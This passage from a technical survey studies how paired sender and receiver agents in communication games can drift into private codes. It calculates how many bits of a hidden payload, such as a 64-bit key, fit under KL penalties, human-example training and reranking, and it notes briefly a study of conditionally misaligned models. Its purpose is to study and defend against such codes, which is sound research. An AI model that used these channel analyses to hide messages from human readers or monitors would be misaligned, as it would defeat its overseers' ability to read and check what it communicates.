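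These figures are calculations, and no experiment in the drift literature measured a payload against *r*/β. The nearest measurement is the listener gap in the picture game, which was 20 points without a KL penalty and 10 with one. That is consistent with a penalty that discourages use of a channel without closing it, although clumsy English may account for part of each gap.

### From nats per token to bits per message

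Training code often reports KL in a form that makes it look smaller than it is. *CatalyticMLLM* averages the log ratios over the length of the output, so its KL is in nats per token. To get bits per message, a tester has to multiply by the number of tokens and divide by ln 2, or about 0.693. Take an invented example, in which a sender averages 0.05 nats per token and each message has 200 tokens. This comes to 10 nats, or 14.4 bits per message. If the reference model lacked the payload, 14.4 bits would be the ceiling, and a 64-bit key could fit in five messages. (If longer messages also depart further from the reference per token, multiplying the two averages gives too low a total. Adding up the log ratios within each message first avoids the problem.)

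Averaging over tokens also weakens the penalty itself. Suppose one of the two captions appears inside a 100-token message and the sender copies the reference everywhere else. The average divides the penalty for the hidden bit by 100, as if β were 100 times smaller. A nominal *r*/β of 0.1 then has the effect of a ratio of 10, and the sender's best policy passes 0.999 bits instead of 0.002. A longer message gives the sender more places to hide information and, under this form of the penalty, a smaller penalty for using each one.

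### Rewarding likelihood without the entropy term

Some anchors that look like a KL penalty are missing half of it. Expanding the logarithm in the definition gives

KL(π || π₀) = −H(π) − E[log π₀(*m*)]

Keeping the KL low means writing sentences to which the reference model assigns high probability (the second term) and keeping the choice among them random (the entropy H(π) in the first term). A plain log-likelihood reward has only the second term. In the caption example, both sentences are equally likely, so this reward is the same whether the sender chooses between them by coin toss or signals the dog every time. The sender does best to signal every time, no matter how heavily the experimenter weights likelihood.

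A log-likelihood reward does have some effect if one sentence is more likely than the other. Suppose the reference model gives "sits" a probability of 0.6 and "is sitting" 0.4, a difference of 0.41 nats. With a likelihood weight of β, using the less likely caption lowers the reward by 0.41β. The sender will use that caption as a signal if conveying the payload adds more reward than this, and will otherwise write "sits" for every picture. A heavy weight can close a channel by pushing the sender toward one standard sentence for each meaning. But the channel stays open if the sender can find alternatives that are almost equally likely, and longer messages offer more of them.

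Lee and colleagues illustrate the weakness of likelihood alone with an invented message. An agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion", constrained only to produce plausible English, might write "democracy is a political system". A partner that has learned the code would still understand the message, even though the sentence's ordinary meaning conveys nothing about the animals.

They added the log-probability of each English message under a language model to the sender's reward in the translation game. They tried four language models. One was trained on WikiText103, a general text collection, two on image captions (MS COCO and Flickr30k), and one on all three datasets.

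| Language model in the reward | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| WikiText103 | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| MS COCO | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Flickr30k | 24.85 | 27.60 |
| All three | 23.60 | 27.67 |

By these scores, the reward worked well. The best version recovered 12.67 of the 14.80 points of English BLEU that the unanchored sender had lost, and the German also improved by 2 to 3 points. A language model trained on captions helped more than one trained on general text, as expected in a game about captions.

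Other measurements show that grammar recovered more than meaning did. Lee and colleagues measured how often a sender reproduced the words in human translations of a set of TED talks, broken down by word type. The likelihood reward raised the rate for the infinitive "to" from 22% to 55%, but the rate for nouns rose only from 38% to 39% and for verbs from 17% to 18%. The rate for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Substitutions like "punk" for "child" became less common but didn't disappear.

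In one example, the French caption describes an American football player in white and red talking to a coach. The sender with the likelihood reward wrote "a player of white and red talking to a coach", followed by stray quotation marks. The receiver's German translation includes "Fußballspieler" (football player), although the English doesn't mention football. The word may come from information in the English wording, or the receiver may only have defaulted to the most common kind of player in captions. A single example can't show which happened, and neither can BLEU, because it scores the German word the same either way.

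Lee and colleagues gave the sender an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, in addition to the likelihood reward. With equal weights, the two would amount to a KL penalty toward a reference that doesn't receive the French sentence. But they tuned the weights separately, so the balance could differ from that of a true KL penalty. The output suggests that the likelihood reward dominated, because the sender overused very common tokens and used only 2,438 distinct tokens across the development captions, down from 2,867 before the game. Less variety may mean less room for a payload, but a count of distinct tokens doesn't show whether the remaining variety depended on the picture.

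Lu and colleagues compared the two kinds of anchor directly, also in the translation game. Their reference was a language model trained on MS COCO captions, and their main result used a weight of 0.1 because other values had done no better. With the full KL penalty, agents scored worse than unanchored agents on both German and English. With the likelihood reward but no entropy term, agents scored better than unanchored agents on both languages, but still drifted more than agents trained with seeded iterated learning. Lu and colleagues think the entropy term made the drift worse by encouraging exploration.

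The choice of reference probably contributed. Their language model didn't receive the French sentence, so a penalty toward it penalises overt content. A sender that only minimised KL toward this model would write random captions, as fluent as the model's own but unrelated to the French, while one that only maximised likelihood would write the single most likely caption every time. Neither would be a useful translator, but at a moderate weight the KL penalty's entropy term adds randomness to sentences that are supposed to specify a particular scene. A reference that received the French sentence would have this effect less, because the sender could match its probabilities and still translate. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against KL penalties in general.

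The comparison shows how a researcher could choose the wrong anchor for preventing hidden messages. The version without the entropy term won on both of the usual scores, but the entropy term is what penalizes a sender for choosing among equally likely sentences according to a payload. This is an inference from the formula, since Lu and colleagues didn't measure payloads. Neither pair of agents may have hidden anything, or both may have. But a team that compared the two anchors on BLEU would have discarded the only one with some protection against messages hidden in the wording.

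They also point out that a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the sender, corresponds to training on human-written examples.

### What a stronger penalty costs

A larger β reduces the payload, but it also restrains changes that improve performance, so developers have a reason to keep it small. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a version of this trade-off for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. They consider training that rewards only the final answer, and they measure drift by the KL divergence from human text to the model. They show that for any limit on drift, some looser limit permits a higher expected reward. They also show that the reward alone places no limit on drift, because the intermediate text can change by any amount without lowering the reward, as long as the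 answers stay right.

The proof that limiting drift limits reward relies on the fact that a model gets the most reward by putting all of its probability on the most likely answer, while human text leaves some probability for every alternative. Becoming more certain of its answers can therefore increase both the model's reward and its drift, even if it writes the intermediate steps the same way. In a sender-receiver game, the receiver gives the answer and the penalty applies only to the sender's message, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. Sullivan and Koller also leave open how steep the trade-off is on practical tasks, where a small amount of drift may be enough for acceptable performance.

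They do cite one practical case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate text. Its developers found that penalising the mixture made the text more readable but lowered performance. The penalty was not a KL penalty, and the experiment involved one model instead of a sender and a receiver, but the developers still had to give up performance to make the text more readable.

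In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small language model on arithmetic and found that a few "critical tokens" strongly affected whether it succeeded. They relaxed the KL penalty on those tokens to encourage exploration, which made training more efficient. Their experiment had no receiver or payload, but in a setup with a sender and receiver, the tokens that most affect the reward could include those that carry a hidden signal. Relaxing the penalty on those tokens would raise *r*/β for the choices where *r* was already largest.

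## Mixing human-written examples into training

Instead of penalising departures from a model of English, supervised self-play keeps training the sender on English that people wrote, alongside the game. The simplest version adds two losses together:

L = L_game + α L_human

L_game falls as the agents get better at the game. L_human is the average of −log π(*m*|*o*) over a set of human examples, where *o* is what the person was describing and *m* is what they wrote. It falls as the sender gives the human wording a higher probability, and α sets its weight in the total loss. Developers can also alternate between updates on the game and updates on the human examples. The ratio of the two kinds of update then has roughly the same effect as α.

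### Which should come first

Lowe and colleagues used two games to compare different orders of studying examples of a target language and playing. In one game, the agents had to learn an artificial language for objects with six properties and ten possible values for each. In the other, the sender described a photograph in English and the receiver had to pick it out of ten. In both games, the agents learned the target language best when they trained on all of the examples before playing. Agents that invented a language first and studied the target language afterwards did worse.

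A small game with ten values and ten words shows why. The examples covered only some of the words. When the examples came first, playing the game extended the language sensibly to the values they had left out. When the game came first, the examples corrected only the words they covered. Different words ended up with the same meaning, and the code stopped working.

Lowe and colleagues describe self-play after supervised learning as filling in the gaps, but the reward doesn't determine how the agents fill them. If the examples fix four of the ten words, there are 6! = 720 ways to match the other six words to the other six values. All 720 earn the same reward, but only one is the target language.

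Training on the human examples once and then playing indefinitely also works badly. In the photograph game, this schedule did much worse than schedules that kept returning to the human captions. Performance on human language usually dropped after each round of play and recovered after the next round of captions. Freezing the sender for part of training helped slightly, but the differences among the alternating schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the same ranking would hold in other games.

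These scores measure how well the trained receiver understood human messages, so they provide little evidence about what the sender wrote. More direct evidence about private conventions comes from Lowe and colleagues, who trained 50 pairs of agents with 10,000 human examples and then swapped partners. The agents did slightly better with their original partners, so some co-adaptation seems to have remained despite the human examples.

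### What the human examples penalise

Let *p* be the probabilities with which people write different captions for a picture. Averaged over those captions, L_human equals the entropy of *p* plus KL(*p* || π). The sender can't change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the KL. The usual KL penalty runs in the opposite direction, averaging over the sender's messages instead of people's. L_human is therefore highest when the sender gives a very low probability to something a person would have said.

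Return to the two captions, and suppose that people write "is sitting" and "sits" equally often whether or not there is a dog. If the sender follows its dog code 90% of the time, it gives a probability of 0.9 to one caption and 0.1 to the other. The extra supervised loss is

½ log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.74 bits

The payload is 1 − H₂(0.9) = 0.53 bits, which is also what a KL penalty would count, since the visible drift is zero.

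| How often the sender follows the code | Payload (bits) | Extra supervised loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

A sender that always follows the code gives zero probability to a caption that people write half of the time, so its loss is infinite. This makes supervised self-play tougher than a KL penalty on a code that earns a large reward. Under a KL penalty with *r*/β = 10, where *r* is the reward for getting the dog right, the sender's best policy was to follow the code 99.995% of the time. With supervised self-play and *r*/α = 10, the best policy follows it about 95% of the time, which passes 0.72 bits per message instead of 0.999. (This assumes that the human examples have the same mix of pictures as the game.)

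But a sender can hide information with a smaller increase in L_human, because L_human depends only on the probabilities of things that people wrote. Suppose the sender writes captions exactly as people do 99% of the time. In the other 1%, it uses one of 1,024 grammatical and accurate sentences that don't occur in human captions, and its choice tells the receiver which of 1,024 payloads it is sending. That choice carries 10 bits, so the average payload is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 bits per message. The supervised loss rises by only −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.014 bits, because each human caption becomes 1% less likely. The payload can exceed this extra loss, as it does here, but it can't exceed the KL divergence from human captions, so a KL penalty would be at least 0.1 bits.

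### The pictures nobody captioned

All of these penalties depend on the human examples covering the situations in which the sender would use its code. L_human contains π(*m*|*o*) only for the *o* that people described. The sender's messages about anything else affect the loss only indirectly, because the same network weights produce all of its messages.

The payload also has to vary within the human examples. Suppose that no captioned picture has a dog, but half of the pictures in the game do. The sender must mix its two captions evenly when there is no dog, but it can write "is sitting" for every picture with a dog without raising the supervised loss. Each message then carries 0.31 bits about whether the picture has a dog. If the sender reserves a third wording for dogs, such as "a child is seated on a rock", each message carries the full bit.

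In the translation game, the human examples come from TED talks and the game uses image captions, so the two barely overlap. A sender that can tell a talk from a caption could translate talks into ordinary English and use a code for captions, and L_human would be as low as if it used ordinary English for both. In the small Lewis game, Lu and colleagues labelled ten objects and had the agents play with 30 others. If they drew the ten at random, an average of two or three of the 25 words would be missing from the examples. They also suspect that the agents overfitted the ten examples, because the language score became unstable late in training.

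This coverage argument shows that the loss permits such a sender, but training may not find one. Networks generalise from their examples, sometimes very well. Lu and colleagues used only ten labelled examples because, with more, the agents solved the whole game in the prescribed language, which left no drift to study. Lowe and colleagues calculated that 14 well-chosen examples are enough to work out all 60 words of their larger artificial language, which describes a million objects.

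Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give a general reason why a few examples may be enough. Agents that play well together must follow a workable convention, and there are far fewer workable conventions than possible behaviours. In their traffic game, ten agents trained on reward alone learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. Twenty observed actions from an existing group, two per driver, were enough for a new agent to learn which side the group drove on, but far too few to teach it to drive by imitation.

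But each object in the artificial languages has exactly one correct message, so the sender has no choices left once the examples have fixed the words. English examples can teach a sender that two captions both describe a child on a rock without settling which one to use when there is a dog. A sender and receiver that use the choice of caption as a signal can fit the examples, and so can a pair that ignores it, so knowing that the agents follow a workable convention doesn't rule out the signal.

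Lerer and Peysakhovich also found that supervision can create a split convention. Five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Ordinarily they all settle on A or all on B. If the experimenter forces one agent to choose A, the other four can still settle on B. A sender that writes English on the captioned pictures and a code elsewhere would have a similarly split convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest gradually reducing the weight on the examples to zero to avoid such outcomes, although a constant weight seemed to cause no trouble in their games. Reducing the weight would be risky where hidden messages are the concern, because it would also remove the penalty for using a code on the captioned pictures.

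### Tests of the coverage argument

No experiment has measured how much payload a sender passes inside and outside its human examples. The closest in design is an early experiment by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. Their sender saw two images and sent a single symbol to tell the receiver which was the target. It spent half of the time playing this game and the other half learning to label photographs with 100 object names, using the same 100 symbols. When the target was an object with a label, the sender used the correct label in 47% of cases, compared with 1% expected by chance. The agents communicated almost perfectly, so more than half of their successes used a symbol other than the correct label.

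The agents then played with images that mostly showed none of the labelled objects, and again reached perfect communication. The experimenters picked 298 image pairs on which the receiver had chosen correctly and showed people the same images with the sender's word. Only 25 of the pairs contained images that people had described using any of the 100 words. The participants chose the right image 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They often succeeded by association, for example when the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea. But the receiver got far more information from the words than the participants did. This supports the idea that agents settle on private meanings where the human examples give no guidance. It doesn't show that agents would do the same when writing good English, since this sender could use only single words and usually had no correct one to choose.

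In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found the mismatch in the translation game while looking for the cause of a different problem. Supervised self-play kept the English close to human translations for about 150,000 training steps, and then the English BLEU score suddenly and reproducibly collapsed. A larger α delayed the collapse, and may have prevented it in some runs, but also lowered the German score.

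They suspected that the difference between talks and captions was the cause, so they compared the directions in which the two losses pushed the sender's weights. Early in training the directions were unrelated, with a cosine similarity around zero. When the English collapsed, the similarity turned negative, which means that improving on one loss was starting to make the other worse. They say it is still unclear how this conflict leads to drift.

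The result only partly fits the coverage argument. It suggests that human examples from the wrong source are a weak anchor. But a sender that had fully separated talks from captions could have improved on either without affecting the other. These were small recurrent networks, and a larger model might find the separation easier. The collapse also showed clearly in the English scores, whereas a hidden code would not affect them.

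*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such a separation can happen in language models. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. Mixing in ordinary, helpful chat data made the models behave well in typical evaluations, but the bad behaviour returned when prompts contained cues from the training data. It also returned when the bad and benign examples differed completely in format and subject. These models learned the behaviour from examples, with no game reward or trained receiver, so they are evidence only that a model can keep two habits apart by context.

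### Raising the weight on human examples

A developer might hope to make up for poor coverage with a larger α. Lu and colleagues tried three values of α in the translation game, averaging five runs for each.

| Training on the game | German BLEU | English BLEU | Correct image found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained agents) | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9 |
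| Both agents, no human examples | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7 |
| Both agents, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6 |
| Both agents, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7 |
| Both agents, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5 |

The last column is the share of messages for which a separately trained model picked the right image out of 20. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 brought back all of the lost English at no measurable cost in German, since a difference of 0.08 is well within the variation between runs. Raising it again to 5 gained 1.11 points of English and lost 2.71 of German. A developer who looked at these scores would choose α = 1 and consider the problem solved. (The figures come from the point in each run where German scored highest, so they don't include any later collapse.)

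With α = 1, the German score was 5.33 points higher than with a frozen sender, but the English score was almost the same. The sender must have changed its English in a way that helped the receiver but hardly affected BLEU. Part of the change was probably an improvement that any reader of English could benefit from. The image model did a little better with the new messages, and people who could see the French preferred them to the pretrained sender's in 60% of comparisons, though there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. The rest could be a private convention between sender and receiver. To find out, Lu and colleagues could have given the same messages to an equally capable receiver that had learned from human captions and had never trained with the sender, but they didn't run this test.

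The picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues did include outside listeners. Increasing the weight tenfold affected them much less than it affected the fluency scores.

| | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under a language model | −18.08 | −10.68 |
| Log-probability given the target image | −19.67 | −10.64 |
| Joint listener's accuracy | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Human accuracy | 0.71 | 0.69 |
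| Listener gap | 0.23 | 0.21 |

For one picture, the sender with the lower weight wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent", and the one with the higher weight wrote "mike is sitting on the ground". The higher weight made the English far more natural, but people were no better at finding the right picture. The gap shrank by two points, less than the sampling error in the human scores, and only because the joint listener got worse. The difference between the two listeners fell from 0.54 to 0.42 bits, so the higher weight may have removed some private information, but most of the difference remained.

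Poor coverage is a less likely explanation here than in the translation game, because the human captions described scenes from the same collection that the agents played with. A finite weight penalizes a code without ruling it out, and the sender may have found one whose benefit outweighed the penalty. Some of the gap may come from captions that were fluent but unhelpful, since people did better with captioners that had never played the game.

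## Choosing among sentences from a frozen language model

KL penalties and human examples discourage a private code, but a large enough reward can override them. Reranking limits such a code regardless of the size of the reward. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a captioner on human captions and then froze it, so training on the game could not change how it generated sentences. For each pair of images, the captioner randomly samples 20 candidate sentences based on the target image. A small trained policy, the reranker, then uses both images to choose which sentence to send. The receiver's reward changes only the reranker.

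The division also helps the system find a sentence that distinguishes the target from the other picture. The captioner has only described one image at a time, so it may mention a hat that appears in both. The reranker can instead choose a sentence about a tent that appears only in the target.

Because every message comes from the captioner, its English can't deteriorate far. If the captioner writes a certain kind of sentence with probability *p*, at least one of 20 candidates will be of that kind with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. So if 1% of the captioner's sentences are ungrammatical, at most about 18% of the messages can be, even if the reranker picks an ungrammatical candidate whenever there is one. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, saw a mild version of this in a similar system for the same clip-art pictures. When they chose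 candidates purely by how well a model listener would understand them, the captions became somewhat disfluent. Giving the captioner's probability a weight of 0.02 brought fluency back to 4.8 out of 5, the same as the captioner's score.

The candidates may also be false. In the 2019 workshop paper *Structural and functional learning for learning language use*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman warn that a reranker could end up describing cats as dogs, especially if it draws many samples and gives little weight to the captioner's probabilities.

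The reranker can still signal through its choices when the captioner is frozen. For example, it can use the two-caption code for dogs whenever both captions are on the list.

### Two ways to score a candidate

The product-of-experts reranker multiplies two scores. One is the captioner's probability for the sentence, which the experimenter can weight or ignore. The other comes from the trained part of the sender, which merges the two images into a single vector, turns the words of the candidate into another vector, and measures how well the two match. In symbols, where *s* is the sentence, *t* the target, *u* the pair of images, *u_t* the target image and λ the caption weight:

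π(*s* | *u*, *t*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *u*, *t*) × *p*(*s* | *u_t*)^λ

The trained score *p*(*s* | *u*, *t*) sums to one over the 20 candidates. It does not predict how anyone will read the sentence, and the reranker can learn to favor any sentence for any pair of images if doing so earns reward.

The noisy-channel reranker replaces that score with a prediction about the listener:

π(*s* | *u*, *t*) ∝ *p*(*t* | *s*, *u*) × *p*(*s* | *u_t*)

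The trained part of the noisy-channel reranker compares the candidate's words with each image separately, and the two results sum to one. This makes *p*(*t* | *s*, *u*) the predicted probability that a listener who reads *s* will pick the target. If Mike has a hat in both pictures, "Mike has a hat" should score about 0.5, while a sentence that fits only the target should score close to 1. Andreas and Klein's system also chose sentences with a listener model, but that model learned from human captions and then stayed fixed, whereas the game's reward trains the reranker's listener model.

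### How many bits a choice can carry

How much the reranker can signal depends partly on whether the receiver knows the list of candidates. It could know the list if, for example, both agents ran the same captioner on the same image with the same random seed. The receiver would then learn from the message only which of the 20 sentences the sender picked, so the choice could carry at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits.

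A receiver that doesn't know the list of candidates learns less, because the list may not have included the sentence that encodes the sender's message. Suppose the captioner writes each of the two rock captions half of the time. With two candidates, there is a one-in-four chance that both are the wrong caption, so the payload is at most 1 − H₂(¼) = 0.19 bits. With five candidates, the chance falls to 1 in 32 and the limit rises to 0.80 bits. With 20, the list almost always includes the caption the sender needs.

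The general limit comes from the KL divergence between the sender and the captioner. Suppose the sender ranks all of the captioner's possible sentences by how well they signal a given payload, and sends the highest-ranked of its *n* candidates. Let *v* be the share of the captioner's output that ranks above a particular sentence. That sentence wins only if none of the other *n* − 1 candidates ranks above it, which has probability (1 − *v*)^(*n*−1). Any of the *n* candidates could be the winner, so the sender writes the sentence *n*(1 − *v*)^(*n*−1) times as often as the captioner does. (This assumes that repeated sentences are rare.) Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the sender's messages gives

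KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For 20 candidates, this is ln 20 − 19/20 = 2.05 nats, or 2.95 bits.

This formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, though researchers had often treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the limit in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and showed that the true value can be far lower when the model has few distinct outputs. With only two equally likely captions, for instance, the KL divergence can't exceed one bit however many candidates the sender draws. Mroueh (2024) extended the proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* to cases where several sentences can earn the same reward.

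These proofs concern a sender that always takes its top-ranked candidate, but the limit holds for any way of choosing from the list. If a group of sentences makes up a share *p* of the captioner's output, a list of *n* candidates will contain none of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the sender then can't choose one under any rule. Always taking the top-ranked candidate already favors the best sentences as strongly as this limit allows.

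| Candidates | Ceiling if the receiver knows the list (bits) | Ceiling if it doesn't (bits) | Fewest messages for a 64-bit key, list unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 230 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 70 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 32 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 2.95 | 22 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 8 |

A ceiling of 2.95 bits doesn't restrict the agents in the picture game, which needs only one bit. A developer would have to cut the list to four candidates to bring the ceiling below one bit, and shorter lists produce worse messages. In Andreas and Klein's system, people picked the right image 66% of the time with one candidate, 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. The last tenfold increase raised accuracy by two percentage points and the ceiling by 3.3 bits. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to perform poorly with a general-purpose language model, because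 its samples may not suit the situation. A developer who used such a model would therefore have a reason to draw many more candidates.

The ceiling rises slowly, by about one bit each time the number of candidates doubles. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) shows more generally that the number of samples a selector needs to imitate a different distribution can grow exponentially with that distribution's KL divergence from the original. To send a 64-bit key in a single message, a reranker would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ candidates.

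But the ceilings of separate messages add up, so 22 messages with 20 fresh candidates each could be enough. The ceilings also add up within a message if the system chooses it piece by piece, as in a blockwise version of the method that Beirami and colleagues also analyse. Ten pieces with 20 candidates each have a combined ceiling of 29.5 bits.

### What the captioner gives away by itself

Like any KL ceiling, this one doesn't count information revealed by the reference model's own wording. The captioner is given the target but not the distractor, so the ceiling applies to what a message reveals about the distractor but not to what the captioner's usual wording reveals about the target.

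A captioner can convey a surprising amount of information this way. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) paired a standard captioning network with a standard image-retrieval network that had never trained with it. The retriever had to find the right image among ten nearly identical video frames, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time. It succeeded 27.9% of the time with the network's captions and 17.4% of the time with captions by people who had seen all ten frames and were trying to tell them apart.

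Dessì and colleagues then tested people on a subset of the images, chosen so that the retriever had got half of them right. Given the same network captions, people found the right frame only 12.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. The 37-point difference exaggerates the retriever's usual advantage, because the selection fixed its score at 50%.

Both networks used a version of the same image encoder, CLIP, which may have led them to associate words and images in similar ways. They had no opportunity to develop a shared code, yet the captions carried information that the retriever could use but people couldn't read. A reranker built on such a captioner would have a hidden channel even before training.

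### Choosing among captions that people wrote

Lazaridou and colleagues eliminated the influence of the captioner's habits by having the product-of-experts reranker choose among human captions, up to five for each target image. Every message was then fluent English that a person had written about the right picture. The captions for an image stay the same from game to game, so the ceiling for a known list applies, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

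Lazaridou and colleagues varied how much of the system the joint reward could change. The sender and receiver each process images with a ResNet, a vision network pretrained on photographs. In the main study, both ResNets stayed frozen while the rerankers trained. In this experiment, they also trained the sender's ResNet, and then both ResNets.

| Trained on the joint reward, besides the receiver's other weights | Joint listener | Human | Gap (points) | Joint (bits) | Human (bits) |
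|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −4 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Reranker and sender's vision network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +2 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Reranker and both vision networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +8 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

When both vision networks were trained, the receiver got about 0.29 bits more per message than people did from human-written sentences. This figure uses the same conversion as before, which assumes that errors are spread evenly.

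People were 88% accurate with these captions, compared with 81% with a caption picked at random, so the sender was still choosing partly for ordinary meaning. But as more of the system adapted, the receiver's accuracy rose by eight points while people's fell by four.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the largest gap, but Lazaridou and colleagues state the number of human judgements only for their main comparison, where it was 400 per sender. If they collected as many here, each human score has a sampling error of about three points either way. The eight-point gap would then be well outside that range, the two-point gap could easily be zero, and the fall in human accuracy from 92% to 88% would be borderline. With 50 judgements, as in their games between two people, even the eight-point gap would be uncertain. They also give only one result for each setting, so the table doesn't show how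 much the gap would vary if they retrained the agents.

A better vision network could also raise the receiver's score without any private code. The ResNet had been trained on photographs, and further training on clip art may have helped it detect more details. Better vision alone wouldn't explain why people got worse, but the sender may also have shifted toward captions about small details that the receiver could now detect and hurried annotators overlooked. Such captions would widen the gap even if they kept their ordinary meaning. To separate this explanation from a private code, a researcher could give the adapted receiver human-written captions that the sender hadn't chosen. If its accuracy rose on those too, better vision would account for at least part of the gap.

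The shared habits that Dessì and colleagues found are a less likely cause. The two agents started with the same vision network in all three settings, and when both copies stayed frozen, the receiver did worse than people.

Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the gap to co-adaptation. They interpret the "Mike has a hat" case as a "pact" between sender and receiver, and compare it to the conceptual pacts psychologists have observed between people. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025) notes in its review of earlier experiments that people who play picture games together do invent meanings for each other. The hat example is weak evidence of a pact, because a receiver that didn't understand the phrase would still pick the right picture half the time. The gap across the whole test is better evidence, but it doesn't show what any particular caption had come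 to mean.

In the main study, both vision networks stayed frozen, but the product-of-experts rerankers still had gaps of 11 and 13 points with the captioner's sentences. With human captions and frozen vision networks, the gap was −4 points. The captioner supplied 20 candidates, compared with at most five human captions, and some of its sentences were false, such as "the tent is in the tree". A false sentence gives the sender an extra signal that a true one wouldn't. Either difference could explain the larger gaps, but no experiment varied them separately.

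### Why the noisy-channel reranker showed no gap

With the captioner's sentences, of the senders trained on the game, only the noisy-channel reranker showed no gap between its joint listener (83%) and people (86%). A fixed listener that had never trained with this reranker scored 84%, so training together gave the joint listener no measurable advantage. For the two product-of-experts rerankers, the joint listener scored 8 and 11 points higher than the fixed one.

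The noisy-channel reranker's messages were easier for people to use than those of the product-of-experts reranker with caption weight 1, even though they were less typical English. Their average log-probability under the language model was −10.02, compared with −8.95 for the product-of-experts messages. The usual scores would not have shown that the noisy-channel reranker was safer.

A likely reason is that the noisy-channel reranker chooses sentences that its model predicts a listener will match to the target rather than the distractor. This favors specific descriptions, such as "jenny is wearing a funny hat", which help any reader of English. The listener model can also at most double the weight of a perfect sentence relative to an uninformative one, because a perfect sentence scores 1 and one that fits both images scores 0.5. The trained score in the product-of-experts version has no such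 limit.

Neither feature rules out a private code. Suppose the receiver has learned the two-caption code for dogs. The noisy-channel model can learn it too, because it scores the words against each image separately, as the receiver does. When only the target has a dog, the model will correctly predict that "is sitting" leads the listener to the target. It can also reject "sits" almost completely, since the formula sets no lower limit on the score of a sentence that points to the distractor. The sender would then be using the code while choosing sentences with an accurate model of its listener.

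Whether this listener model protects people therefore depends on whose interpretations it learns to predict. It learns from the joint reward, so it comes to predict this receiver, including any private conventions the receiver has picked up. In *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the sender's internal listener also learned to imitate the sender's actual partner, but that partner had already learned from human captions. Giving the internal listener a high weight raised accuracy on difficult games from 83% to 88% and made the English more fluent. The benefit came from imitating a partner that read ordinary English, and a listener trained on the joint reward may stop reading it that way.

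Training the listener model on human language isn't always enough either. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained senders against a fixed listener that had learned from ordinary descriptions of coloured shapes. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, the sender reached 94% accuracy on new games with that listener but only 36% with another listener of the same kind. Guessing among the three images would give 33%. The listener was confident about strings unlike its training data, and the sender exploited this. A reranker couldn't write such strings. But even with a vocabulary of 15 tokens, accuracy fell from 90% to 80% when the listener changed. Using 30 listeners with different training data narrowed the gap for the large vocabulary.

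*Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021) raises a similar concern about senders that reason about listeners in a colour game. These senders matched people's word choices less closely than a simpler sender did. The paper suggests that one of them may have produced pragmatic drift by exploiting fine gradations in its learned word meanings, but it didn't test how people would interpret the new messages.

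The noisy-channel result is therefore good evidence about one trained pair in one game, but weak evidence that the design is safe in general. Lazaridou and colleagues unfroze the vision networks only with the product-of-experts reranker. Repeating that experiment with the noisy-channel version would show whether its listener model stays close to human readers when the receiver can change more.

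## Seeded iterated learning

Unlike reranking, seeded iterated learning doesn't limit how many bits a choice of sentence can carry. It lets a copy of the sender drift during the game, then briefly trains the original on the copy's messages, in the hope that the original won't learn the copy's private habits.

### The training cycle

Lu and colleagues start with a sender and receiver pretrained on human language, and they call this pair the student. Each cycle has five steps:

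1. Copy the student's sender and receiver. The copies are the teacher.
2. Train the teacher pair on the game for *k*₁ steps, with nothing holding its messages to English.
3. Have the teacher's sender label a set of observations with messages by greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest word at each position.
4. Train the student's sender to reproduce those messages for *k*₂ steps.
5. Freeze the student's sender and train the student's receiver on the game for *k*₂′ steps, so that it adapts to the new messages.

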